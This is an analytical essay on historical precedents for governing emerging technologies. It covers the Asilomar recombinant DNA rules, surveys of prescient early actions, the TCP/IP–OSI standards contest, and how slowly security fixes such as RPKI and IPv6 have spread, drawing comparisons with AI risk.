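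A year later, new methods made such combinations easy to produce. Scientists at a research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, its members published a letter calling for a voluntary pause on two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria a type of resistance their species did not already have. The second linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone observed the pause, including scientists who disagreed with it.

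The pause gave the scientists time to hold the conference, in February 1975. There they replaced the pause with graded rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, and they deferred a few experiments altogether. Some of the containment was physical, and some was biological, using weakened strains of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provided most of the field's funding, turned the recommendations into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but did so anyway, often more strictly than universities.

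The conference participants expected the rules to loosen as scientists learned more. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed them periodically, and the NIH revised them nearly thirty times over the following decades. Researchers created huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious accidents. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them. Berg told Grace that the committee now mainly oversaw gene therapy in people.

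An agency can revise a funding condition more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, so the rules could start strict and loosen later. The scientists knew this, and many of them wanted to regulate themselves before outsiders did. On the last evening of the conference, a law professor frightened them with a talk about who would be liable if somebody got hurt.

It is harder to say whether the rules would have prevented a disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace supposes that they had been real, with dangerous organisms escaping about once a month and better procedures halving the rate. The procedures would halve the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed. The people making the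 rules had an interest in continuing the research, and several of them noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, which made agreement easier. They also left behind a habit of equating containment with safety. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that this does not work for modified crops and other organisms meant for release.

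Asilomar did not set policy far ahead of the technology. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. The participants did show that a field can restrain itself quickly, which is unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases that somewhat resemble AI development, including Szilard and Asilomar. Self-restraint seemed more likely when the field was small, the risk was vivid, respected scientists and journals were supportive, and the government looked ready to intervene.

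### AI Impacts' search for prescient actions

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for better examples. Its main author, Rick Korzekwa, collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a bounty. He spent about 30 minutes on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A high total meant the case resembled the hardest kind of preparation, in which people act decades ahead on a complicated forecast, without much help or any chance to practise.

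| Criterion | What a high score means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little opportunity to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to past threats would not do | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was serious and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | The wider scientific community gave little support | 2 |
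| Specificity | The action had little use apart from the threat | 2 |

Korzekwa also scored Szilard and Asilomar for comparison, since Grace had already studied them in depth. Szilard received 7.24 and Asilomar 5.70, while the new cases averaged 5.6. The highest of these, at 7.11, was antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming warned about in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Part of that score depends on a doubtful date, because the survey dates the first documented resistance to penicillin to more than twenty years after the lecture.

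Korzekwa concluded that none of the new cases was clearly prescient, though six deserved further research. The others fell short. The geochemist Clair Patterson campaigned against leaded petrol when it was already polluting the air. Programmers could fix the year 2000 bug fairly easily without starting long in advance. Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, acted on a forecast that proved wrong.

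The scores are less precise than they look. One person assigned all of them and described them as highly subjective. He also gave a low and a high estimate for each case, and the high one was on average 80% larger. More than half the cases could have outscored Szilard on their high estimates, so the gap of 0.13 between Szilard and antibiotic resistance isn't meaningful. The scores also depend on the choice of weights. Years in advance and feedback together account for 30 of the 44 points of weight, or about two thirds.

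### Why feedback matters

The cases differed most from efforts to reduce AI risk on feedback. The average score was 3.8 and no case scored above 7, so people preparing for these threats could nearly always learn as they went. The heavy weighting does not explain this result. With the survey's weights, cases lost an average of 1.35 points for feedback and the same for years in advance. With equal weights, they would have lost 0.77 for feedback and 0.39 for years in advance.

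Even the cases that Korzekwa expected to lack feedback had some. Before Hurricane Katrina, planners could study earlier hurricanes. The Swiss army prepared mountain fortifications against an invasion that never came, but it could learn from other countries' wars which weapons and tactics worked. By contrast, many people who work on AI risk expect humanity to have only one chance to control a superintelligence, because a failure might leave nobody able to try again.

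Korzekwa offers two readings. Feedback may be abundant in most situations, even when the people involved don't expect it, and those who prepare for advanced AI may find some too. Or AI risk may really be unusual, in which case past successes give little reason for confidence.

Both could be true, because people can get feedback on one part of a problem and none on another. Szilard and a colleague confirmed in an afternoon that fission releases neutrons, but Szilard had no way to tell whether secrecy was delaying the Germans. Grace suggests that a good intermediate measure can help. People worried that warming might stop an ocean current can track carbon dioxide without waiting for the current to fail, if they are confident that the two are connected. AI developers can also test current models, but they need a reason to think that the results will apply to much more capable ones. The historical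 record is unlikely to settle this, since it cannot include a failed attempt to prevent human extinction.

### MIRI's 2013 studies

MIRI had started with a broader question, asking the researcher Jonah Sinick in 2013 how well people had planned for events decades away. One of his cases was the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who more than a century ago derived an equation that scientists still use for how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Arrhenius badly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. Governments that accepted both his physics and his view of the consequences might have encouraged people to burn more coal. Early policy based on a technical forecast carries a similar risk, because people can correctly predict what a technology will do and still be wrong about whether the effects will be good.

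Sinick also examined whether governments would respond well to a danger once it was near. In MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, he called the 2008 financial crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that they would. People in power had good reason to prevent the crisis, since a crash hurts many of them along with most businesses and workers. Yet senior officials ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks were no agency's responsibility. Sinick based this mainly on one book by a former central banker. He also noted a possible counterexample, the international response to chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which may have been surprisingly swift.

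Sinick was much less impressed by Szilard than AI Impacts was. He did not think the secret patent involved a difficult prediction, because any concentrated source of energy can obviously serve as a weapon, and a Jewish refugee from Hitler would naturally want to keep it from the Nazis. He added that concealing a discovery rarely delays progress for long. AI Impacts called the patent "a reasonably good example", and in 2020 used Szilard as the standard for the other cases. They differed partly because Sinick was asking whether the forecast was impressive, while AI Impacts was asking whether the situation resembled AI risk. But Sinick also took for granted the most difficult part, which was knowing in 1934 that a chain reaction was possible. In its own later study, MIRI credited Szilard with predicting it.

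Quick judgements of this kind can easily be wrong. Sinick at first thought that most of the long-term predictions in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, had failed. After reading the book, he concluded that both critics and defenders had misrepresented it, and that it had made no significant prediction that proved wrong. If AI Impacts made similar errors in the half hour it spent on each lead, some of the rankings could be badly wrong.

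The way people chose these cases is a problem that more research on them would not fix. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013), the post in which Sinick introduced the project and listed possible cases, Carl Shulman argued that many of the cases are famous because someone was right or had a large effect, so the ratio of successes to failures in the list is "almost meaningless". Sinick thought this too strong, but they agreed that systematic differences between the successes and the failures could still be informative. Estimating how often early preparation works would require counting all the long-range warnings in a whole field, including the forgotten ones.

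## How TCP/IP became the Internet's standard

TCP/IP is the pair of protocols that lets computers on different networks exchange data. Engineers working for the US Defense Department designed it in the 1970s, when only a few hundred computers needed it, and billions of devices use it now. People who want early standards for a new technology often cite it as proof that a technical choice can matter more than a law. Its history is easier to learn from than that of Szilard's patent, because the losing side left good records. That side backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival set of standards that engineers and governments worked on for more than fifteen years. In the mid-1980s, OSI's victory seemed inevitable.

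### One message across two networks

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages between machines. Engineers usually divide this work into layers, each doing one job for the layer above it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) defines a protocol as the "rules and conventions" by which a layer on one computer communicates with the same layer on another.

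Telephone networks in the 1960s reserved a circuit for each call. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently invented packet switching, which cuts a message into blocks that travel separately. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the first such network, the ARPANET, in 1969. It later paid for networks that used radio and satellites, but the ARPANET's original protocol, NCP, was inadequate for them. According to *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981), work began in 1973 on a protocol that would run across all of them.

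Suppose a researcher on a radio network sends a page of text to a colleague on the ARPANET. TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, runs on both their computers. The sender's TCP cuts the page into numbered pieces and adds a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, to each piece. IP, the Internet Protocol, puts each piece into a packet marked with the address of the colleague's computer. The radio network carries the packets to a gateway, a machine connected to both networks. The gateway reads the address on each packet and sends it across the ARPANET, first splitting any packet that is too large into fragments.

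IP does not guarantee that packets will arrive, or that they will arrive in order. The receiving computer joins up any fragments, recalculates the checksums to find damaged pieces, and uses the sequence numbers to restore the order. It also acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender's computer retransmits any piece that isn't acknowledged in time. The networks in between only have to carry packets towards an address, so their owners can connect them to the Internet without rebuilding them.

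### Requests for Comments

The Internet's designers first sought approval from a formal standards body. In 1972 researchers from several countries formed the International Network Working Group, chaired by the American computer scientist Vint Cerf. They favoured packets that travel independently of one another, a design developed by the French engineer Louis Pouzin. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitate a telephone call by setting up a connection before sending any data. In 1975 the group submitted a protocol to the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards. The committee, dominated by telephone engineers, rejected it as too risky and untested, according to the historian Andrew Russell's *OSI* in IEEE Spectrum.

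Cerf resigned as chairman and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, where they developed the design they had published in 1974 with a small community of ARPA contractors. These engineers circulated proposals, studies and eventually the protocols themselves in numbered memos called Requests for Comments. According to the National Academies' *Status of DOD and ISO Protocol Implementations and Specifications*, the protocols went through several major revisions between 1974 and 1978, largely because of what researchers learned by using them. Postel was still correcting mistakes in 1981. He told newcomers "DO NOT BE TEMPTED!" to discourage shortcuts like those of some earlier programmers, who had left out the checksum test or failed to put TCP's pieces back in order.

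In 1992 David Clark, a leading Internet engineer, gave this way of working its slogan when he rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Russell studied the phrase in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006). Running code is software that already works. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a recollection by a veteran of the early network, explains rough consensus as "strongly dominant agreement". A few objectors could not stop a proposal, but the others were supposed to take their concerns seriously.

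### The switch of 1 January 1983

In December 1978, the Defense Department ordered its networks to use TCP/IP, and it repeated the order in 1980 and 1982. The ARPANET still ran on NCP, and a computer with only NCP could not communicate directly with one that had only TCP/IP. Postel's plan gave every organisation on the network until 1 January 1983 to change over. In the meantime, a few relay computers running both protocols would pass mail and files between the two groups.

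Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only computers by the number of TCP-only ones, which gives the number of pairs that need a relay. He expected 200 computers in January 1982, including 178 with only NCP and two with only TCP, for a load of 356. He expected the load to peak in September at 85 times 45, or 3,825, and reach zero at the end of the year. If the original 200 had split evenly between NCP-only and TCP-only, the load would have been 10,000, but he expected most owners to run both protocols for a while. Postel called these figures "rather speculative", but they show how small the network was, with 250 computers expected on the day of the switch.

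Some people claimed there was no technical way to make everyone abandon NCP. Postel replied, in a November 1981 message reprinted in Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*, that a simple change to the program on the network's switches would do it.

The day became known as the "birth of the Internet", but the change was more gradual than that name suggests. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Bärwolff (2009) judged from the official progress reports that the change took from early 1982 to mid-1983. But ARPA did stop supporting NCP on the planned date, and its contractors then needed TCP/IP to stay connected.

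### OSI's slow progress

OSI began in 1977 with a proposal from the British computer industry to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its supporters wanted computers from different manufacturers to work together, which would also weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies. The chairman of the ISO committee, the American database expert Charles Bachman, divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top. Separate groups could then write protocols for each layer.

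Every ISO proposal had to pass through four stages: a working draft, a draft proposed international standard, a draft international standard and an international standard. Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, and all of them had commercial interests to protect or favourite projects to advance. IBM's representatives skilfully steered discussions to suit their company. Computer and telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use virtual circuits, so they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. Delegates even argued about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". ISO published the seven-layer model as an international standard in 1984, and standards for particular functions followed.

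OSI had more powerful backers than TCP/IP. IBM, Honeywell and the Digital Equipment Corporation invested heavily in it, and the European Economic Community and many national governments supported it. In the memoir *Untold Internet*, Landweber (2015), one of the Internet's pioneers, says that most European governments and the European Commission refused to fund Internet research. They regarded the Internet as a non-standard American technology.

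The US government nearly gave up TCP/IP too. In 1983 the Defense Department and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for an independent comparison of TCP and its OSI counterpart, TP-4. The National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985) found the two "functionally equivalent". TCP had been in operational use for years and nobody had yet put TP-4 into a large working system, but the committee advised the department to move towards using only TP-4. It expected the rest of the world to adopt TP-4, and estimated that buying standard commercial products would typically save 30% to 80%. A majority wanted to commit immediately, while a minority wanted a successful demonstration first.

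The committee also warned that waiting would be costly. The department's commitment to TCP networks was due to grow by 50% to 100% in eighteen months, and after several years of delay, nearly all its networks would depend on TCP.

Russell says the department officially embraced the committee's advice, but its reply, which Postel (1985) reproduced in *A DoD Statement on the NRC Report*, was more cautious. TP-4 was not yet "a proven commercial offering", so the department would test it when it became one and meanwhile plan for the minority's option. The department could still switch later, but switching became harder with every new TCP network.

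### The GOSIP purchasing rule

In 1988 the US Commerce Department published the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a list of OSI protocols for federal agencies to specify when they bought network equipment. The rule took effect in August 1990. *GOSIP Overview*, a guide from the time, called it "compulsory and binding" for new products and major upgrades.

US government agencies could comply with GOSIP, the rule requiring them to buy OSI software, and still carry on using TCP/IP. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, pointed out that agencies did not have to replace existing equipment and could buy other protocols to run on the same network. Agency heads could also grant waivers if OSI would harm an agency's mission or cost too much. NIST issued the rule but was not responsible for enforcing it. An immediate move to a pure OSI network was unrealistic because OSI's standards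 for routing, network management and directories were still incomplete.

By then many of OSI's supporters were losing hope. In 1989 the OSI advocate Brian Carpenter gave a conference talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation, which he said was the only one he ever got at a technical conference. In June 1992 NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* told buyers that complete open solutions were still unavailable and that they would have to choose a strategy in the meantime.

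A federal panel then reviewed the policy and concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). The panel told agencies to consider which systems they needed to connect, what they already owned, what products cost and what was on the market. According to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, it also recommended recognising the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's protocols, as open international standards. The requirement to specify OSI ended in May 1995 with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995).

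### Why TCP/IP won

TCP/IP probably didn't become the standard mainly because of superior design. OSI's TP-4 was partly derived from TCP, and the National Research Council's committee, which included engineers from IBM, Honeywell and Digital, found neither intrinsically better. But the committee compared only the layers that move data, and OSI as a whole was a much larger and more complicated project.

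Working code gave TCP/IP a clear advantage over OSI, because engineers found mistakes before the specification was final and customers had something to install. Crocker says that OSI "took the union of everyone's wish list", while the Internet's engineers took the intersection. By 1991 even Pouzin, who had helped to inspire OSI, was writing that official policy always recommended OSI but that customers found it easier to connect their systems with TCP products. Working code is a weaker explanation for why TCP/IP beat its other rivals, such as IBM and the telephone companies, which had far more money than ARPA's contractors. IBM had a working network design from 1974, and the telephone companies had published a standard for virtual circuits in 1976.

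Free documents also helped TCP/IP. Anyone could read the Requests for Comments, whereas a company that wanted the OSI standards had to buy paper copies from ISO, one at a time. The price can't have mattered much to a large manufacturer, but Crocker emphasises that free documents attracted more reviewers. He recalls meeting someone in northern Borneo in 1997 who read them.

Free software was probably more important than free documents. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. An IBM engineer in France later asked Russell which any head of computing would choose, a free product that was ready to load or a more complete one that was expensive. Customers saw this as a market choice, although American taxpayers had paid for the free product.

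Start-up firms built TCP/IP into equipment that ordinary companies could buy. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) argues that historians have overlooked these firms by concentrating on government and universities. Large organisations were connecting their computers into networks and their networks to one another, and companies such as 3Com and Cisco sold them the equipment to do so. In 1988 a trade-show network linked the products of 54 vendors, so buyers could see that they worked together. Cisco's sales rose from $649 million in 1993 to $4.1 billion in 1996, but TCP/IP had largely become the standard by then, so those sales are better evidence of how much Cisco gained from its adoption than of why it was adopted.

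Without the Defense Department's money and mandate, TCP/IP might never have had a first community of users. The money paid for years of experiments and let the designers avoid bargaining with the telephone monopolies. Pouzin had no such protection, and after he publicly criticised the French telephone authority, his government cut off funding for his network, Cyclades, between 1975 and 1978. But ARPA's order applied to only a few hundred computers, and although the National Science Foundation later paid for academic networks that used TCP/IP, private companies joined voluntarily. Most of the growth must therefore have another explanation.

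### How a small lead becomes permanent

One explanation for TCP/IP's success is network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a response to Russell's article, called the article accurate but thought it paid too much attention to how committees worked, since the average user did not care whose procedures were better. People wanted to communicate, and more of the people they wanted to reach were already on the Internet. Each person who joined gave others more reason to join.

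This can make a small lead permanent. Suppose two incompatible networks have 60 and 40 users, and a newcomer gets one unit of value from each person they can reach. Out of every ten newcomers, six have no technical preference and join the larger network. The other four think the smaller network is better designed, which is worth 30 units to them. At first they join the smaller one, because 40 plus 30 is more than 60.

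The larger network still gains two more users than its rival from every ten newcomers. After fifty newcomers it has 90 users and the smaller one has 60, so even people who prefer the smaller network's design get 90 units of value from either. Once the larger network gains one more user, everyone after that joins it. After another hundred arrivals, it has about 190 users and its rival still has 60. Neither design has changed, but the smaller network's design would now have to be worth about 130 units more than the larger one's to attract anyone.

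Existing users are stuck as well. All 250 people might be better off if they moved to the smaller network together, but anyone who moved alone would exchange 190 contacts for 60. A shared deadline, such as 1 January 1983, solves this problem if somebody has the authority to set one.

The example exaggerates the larger network's advantage in two ways. It treats every contact as equally valuable, though most people want to reach only a few others. Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, makes the same assumption. The example also leaves out gateways between networks and computers that run both protocols, which reduce the penalty for choosing the smaller network. The 1985 committee planned to use both methods during a move to OSI, and GOSIP allowed agencies to do the same. But a buyer who can already reach everyone through TCP/IP has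 little reason to pay for a second protocol.

The Internet's own engineers later met the same obstacle. By 1992 they saw that IP's addressing was too limited for a much larger network, and several of their leaders recommended considering a protocol from OSI as a replacement. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting in Massachusetts, then removed the leaders who had suggested it. The community defined its own successor to IP, IPv6, in 1996, but in 2013, seventeen years later, IPv6 still carried only about 1% of the world's Internet traffic. ARPA had taken about eighteen months to move its much smaller network, of some 250 computers, to TCP/IP.

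### Did informal standards beat governments?

Landweber says that the National Science Foundation and ARPA never wavered in their support for the Internet, which is hard to reconcile with the popular story that practical engineers defeated bureaucrats. Yet he tells that story persuasively. He says that committees produced a "hodgepodge" while the Internet's engineers tested and improved working software, and that governments elsewhere wasted billions of dollars and left most of the profits to American companies.

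TCP/IP became an informal standard only outside the Defense Department. Inside it, officials had ordered its use since 1978. The two American mandates, for TCP/IP on the ARPANET and for OSI in federal purchases, make a better comparison than engineers against governments:

| | ARPANET switch, 1983 | GOSIP, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Every computer on one network | Federal agencies buying new networks or major upgrades |
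| Treatment of the old protocol | ARPA withdrew support on a fixed date | Agencies could go on buying and using it |
| State of the new protocol | Software already existed for several kinds of machine | Important standards were unfinished |
| Penalty for ignoring the order | Loss of connection | None that NIST could impose |

The government order to move ARPA's computers to TCP/IP succeeded when officials controlled the network and the software was ready. The officials who issued GOSIP had neither advantage. The comparison is imperfect because ARPA had a few hundred computers to move, while the federal government had far more equipment and used it for many more purposes. But GOSIP's failure is poor evidence that government mandates can't work, because the government never told anyone to stop using TCP/IP.

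Russell also disputes that the Internet won because it was more open. ISO's rules gave every interested party the right to take part, which let in companies that wanted to delay the work and delegates with incompatible aims. He thinks this openness was OSI's fatal flaw. In his account, the Internet's designers could move faster partly because they had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department.

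Crocker disputes an important part of Russell's account. He says engineers had to win the agreement of highly independent colleagues every day, so central funding did not lead to central decision-making, although ARPA occasionally intervened at important moments. He also remembers participation in OSI as tightly restricted, and the Internet's work as fairly open from the start and completely open from about 1987.

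Russell and Crocker seem to be using two meanings of "open". ISO gave rival companies and countries a formal say in the result, including some with good reason to obstruct the work. The Internet's engineers let almost anyone read the documents and try the software, but until the late 1980s most of the people doing the work belonged to a community that ARPA had chosen and paid. Russell is right that ISO represented more of the interests at stake. Crocker better explains why the Internet's documents got more scrutiny from people who would use them. A standards body can have one kind of openness without the other, and one that wants both will probably work more slowly than ARPA did.

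### Choosing a standard before a technology is widespread

TCP/IP is good evidence that early technical choices can last. The Defense Department adopted it fourteen years before the National Science Foundation opened its network to commercial traffic in 1992. The choices made in that period, including those that left gaps in security, were much easier to change before the public began using the network.

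The TCP/IP case is weaker evidence that acting early is enough, because OSI was early too. ISO's committee started work in 1977, a year before the Defense Department's first order. Some people now treat OSI as a warning against "anticipatory standardization", or writing standards for a market that hasn't yet settled. ARPA's engineers standardised something they had been running and revising for four years, while ISO's delegates tried to agree on a complete system before anyone had used it.

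The case also does not show that governments can identify the right standard in advance. The expert committee of 1985 had access to both sides and understood the technology well, but it backed OSI, which lost to TCP/IP. Its reasoning was sensible, since a buyer should want to use what everyone else will use. But the committee was partly predicting other people's predictions, and its forecast might have come true if enough governments and manufacturers had finished and installed OSI products in time. Waiting for a demonstration turned out well for the Defense Department because it already had a system that worked.

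Obscurity also helped TCP/IP. Few people expected a research network to become the world's, so its designers could take risks, and IBM and the telephone companies had little reason to fight over it. The companies sent their negotiators to ISO instead. People who write standards for a technology that everyone expects to be important, such as the protocols that connect AI agents, can't count on the same obscurity.

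TCP/IP is also a limited precedent because it is a compatibility standard, not a safety standard. Once a compatibility standard is popular, it needs little enforcement, because anyone who ignores it loses contact with everyone else. The popularity of a safety standard among competitors gives a company no similar reason to adopt it, since the company may save money by ignoring it while other people bear the risk. Network effects can help spread a safety rule if people must follow it to connect to something they want. ARPA could set that condition in 1983 because it controlled the network.

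## What the early Internet protocols left out

TCP/IP's designers gave the Internet few defences against hostile users and too few addresses for everyone who would eventually want one. Engineers have worked on both problems for decades and have written good replacement protocols, but much of the Internet still doesn't use them.

### Clark's order of priorities

The best account of the designers' aims is by Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. David Clark, the engineer who later coined the slogan about "running code", wrote that the main goal was to connect networks that already existed. He listed seven further goals in order of importance:

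1. Communication must continue when networks or gateways fail.
2. The Internet must support several types of service.
3. It must work over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations must be able to manage their own parts of it.
5. It must be cost-effective.
6. Connecting a new computer must take little effort.
7. Operators must be able to account for the resources people use.

Clark stressed that ranking the design goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. The military put survival first and accounting last because, in wartime, keeping messages moving matters more than knowing who sent them. Clark thought the designers of a commercial network would have reversed those two positions.

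The paper's list of goals doesn't include security. When Clark annotated the paper in 2013, he found it odd that the word hadn't come up, and he struggled to reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. The first goal is to survive failures, but nothing in the original text suggests that someone might cause them on purpose. Clark's list of requirements for a future Internet, from about 2008, begins with security.

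The way the designers met their first goal also made hostile users harder to control. Some networks keep a record of each conversation in their switches, so losing a switch can end the conversation. The Internet's designers kept that record in the two computers at the ends, so if one gateway failed, packets could go through another. But a gateway that keeps no such record can't easily detect when those computers misbehave, so the network has to rely on them to behave properly. Clark says his colleagues tolerated this because the first experiments involved only a few versions of the software, which they could control. By 1988 they had anticipated trouble, but "clearly had no view as to how to think about it".

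The engineers who designed the early protocols also had more urgent problems. *Instability and internet design* (Braman, 2016) draws on the almost 750 Requests for Comments they wrote between 1969 and 1979. In 1971 the engineers considered it an improvement when the network crashed only every day or two. Users surveyed the next year reported trouble-free operation 35% of the time on average. The engineers hoped their protocols would last at least a couple of years, because otherwise nobody else would join the network.

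### Adding checks to BGP

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to tell each other where to send traffic. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) explains that BGP has no built-in way to verify these announcements.

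In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. The false route leaked abroad. YouTube was announcing its own route to a block of 1,024 addresses that included those 256, but when two routes overlap, routers use the one that covers fewer addresses. As a result, YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

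The remedy is for whoever holds a block of addresses to publish a digitally signed record naming the network allowed to announce it. Other networks check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict. Regional address registries began offering the records widely in 2011, twenty-two years after BGP appeared. The records first covered a majority of routes in the older address system, IPv4, in 2024, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). Coverage reached a new high of 67% in June 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

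Far fewer networks check the records. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes had valid records, but only 26.6% of the points from which researchers tested the Internet were protected by such checks, according to Hermoso's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Signing a record is easy and carries little risk, but a network that starts checking may cut its customers off from legitimate sites. About 2% of IPv4 routes conflicted with the records, often because of administrative mistakes. A faulty record once took all of North Korea's tiny internet offline, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

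The first networks to act gain very little. Suppose 5% of networks sign their routes and 5%, chosen independently, check other networks' routes. A message is protected only if the sender's network checks and the recipient's has signed, which happens one time in 400. A network that starts checking at that stage protects its customers' messages to only one destination in twenty, but it immediately risks dropping good traffic. With the February 2026 figures, the same calculation gives about 16%. The true figure is probably higher, because a large carrier that rejects a false route also protects the networks behind it. Kentik found that routes conflicting with the records rarely reach more than a third of the Internet.

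A central organisation can speed up adoption. In April 2026 China's national registry began publishing records for the country's major Internet providers, and within months coverage there rose from 4% to 81%. But a registry can only sign routes, and the networks must check them. Before the Chinese campaign, only 13.2% of Hermoso's test points across the Asia-Pacific region were protected by such checks.

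Even if every network checked the records, an attacker could still attract another network's traffic by claiming to be one step away from it, because the records confirm only which network a route should end at. Engineers have designed another signed record, which lists each network's providers, to catch some of these false paths. About 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026, according to *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

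### The long move to IPv6

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, roughly one for every two people alive today. In the mid-1970s some engineers proposed variable-length addresses, which Clark thinks would have served the Internet much better in the long run. The designers rejected the idea because routers of the time would have struggled to read such addresses at full speed, then about 1.5 million bits a second.

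IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) recounts that the first complete specification came out in December 1998, and the pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out more than a decade ago. Huston (2025), APNIC's chief scientist, recalls in *Whatever happened to IPv6?* that in the early 1990s nobody could conceive of a transition lasting more than five years. Huston now projects that it will finish in 2045.

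On 28 March 2026, more than half of Google's users reached it over IPv6 for the first time, at 50.10%. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) gives an average of 43% across several sources, with France at 73% and Spain at 10%. APNIC's own estimate, in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), is 42%, because it weights each country by its number of Internet users. According to a reader's comment on that article, growth has been close to ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that rate, going from 42% to 100% would take until about 2043, close to Huston's date.

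These figures count people, and IPv6's share of traffic may be lower. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that IPv6 was only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. IPv6's share of all traffic is probably higher than its share at exchanges, because big companies such as Google keep copies of popular videos inside Internet providers' networks, and viewers' requests for them never cross an exchange.

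IPv6 has spread slowly because it can't exchange packets directly with IPv4. A company that adopts IPv6 early must keep its IPv4 connection to reach everyone else, so it has the expense of running two systems and at first can't reach anyone new. It also gets no new features, because IPv6 was "just IP, with larger addresses", as Huston put it in a passage that Slashdot's *IPv6 May Already Be Irrelevant* quotes. The shortage of IPv4 addresses didn't force people to switch, because engineers found a way for a whole household, and later thousands of customers, to share one address. This made networks more complicated, but each network's owner could do it without waiting for anyone else.

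The companies with the most to gain from IPv6 were newcomers with no old equipment to protect. Reliance Jio built a huge mobile network in India largely on IPv6, and India now has one of the highest adoption rates. Elsewhere, a few large hosting companies have switched on IPv6 for many customers at once, as CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* describes. Agre (1999), in *The Law of Opposite Numbers*, argues that somebody usually has to subsidise the first users of a network standard, because they risk being stranded if everyone else chooses another. Nobody subsidised the first users of IPv6 on the scale that the US government had for TCP/IP.

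### The Domain Name System

The designers did plan well for some future users. Braman found that they wanted the network to serve every kind of user, including those with the simplest equipment and the slowest connections. Although English speakers dominated the work at the time, the designers adopted a character set with symbols that English speakers did not need. The most important product of this attitude is the Domain Name System, which turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address.

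In the early 1980s, a single office in California kept a list of the name and address of every computer on the network. Each computer copied the whole list, so the total copying grew with the square of the number of computers. With 250 computers, each update meant sending 62,500 entries, which was manageable, but with a million it would have meant sending a trillion.

Paul Mockapetris published a replacement, the Domain Name System, in 1983. He arranged names in a tree. The operator of .com only needs to know where to find example.com, and the owner of example.com can name as many machines as it likes without asking anybody. This division of labour has kept working as the network has grown millions of times larger.

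The domain name system needs a single root, a master list of endings such as .com and .fr, because otherwise the same name could lead to different places. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list. For years that person was mainly Jon Postel, the engineer who had planned the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP. He took the two-letter country endings from an existing international list so he didn't have to decide what counts as a country.

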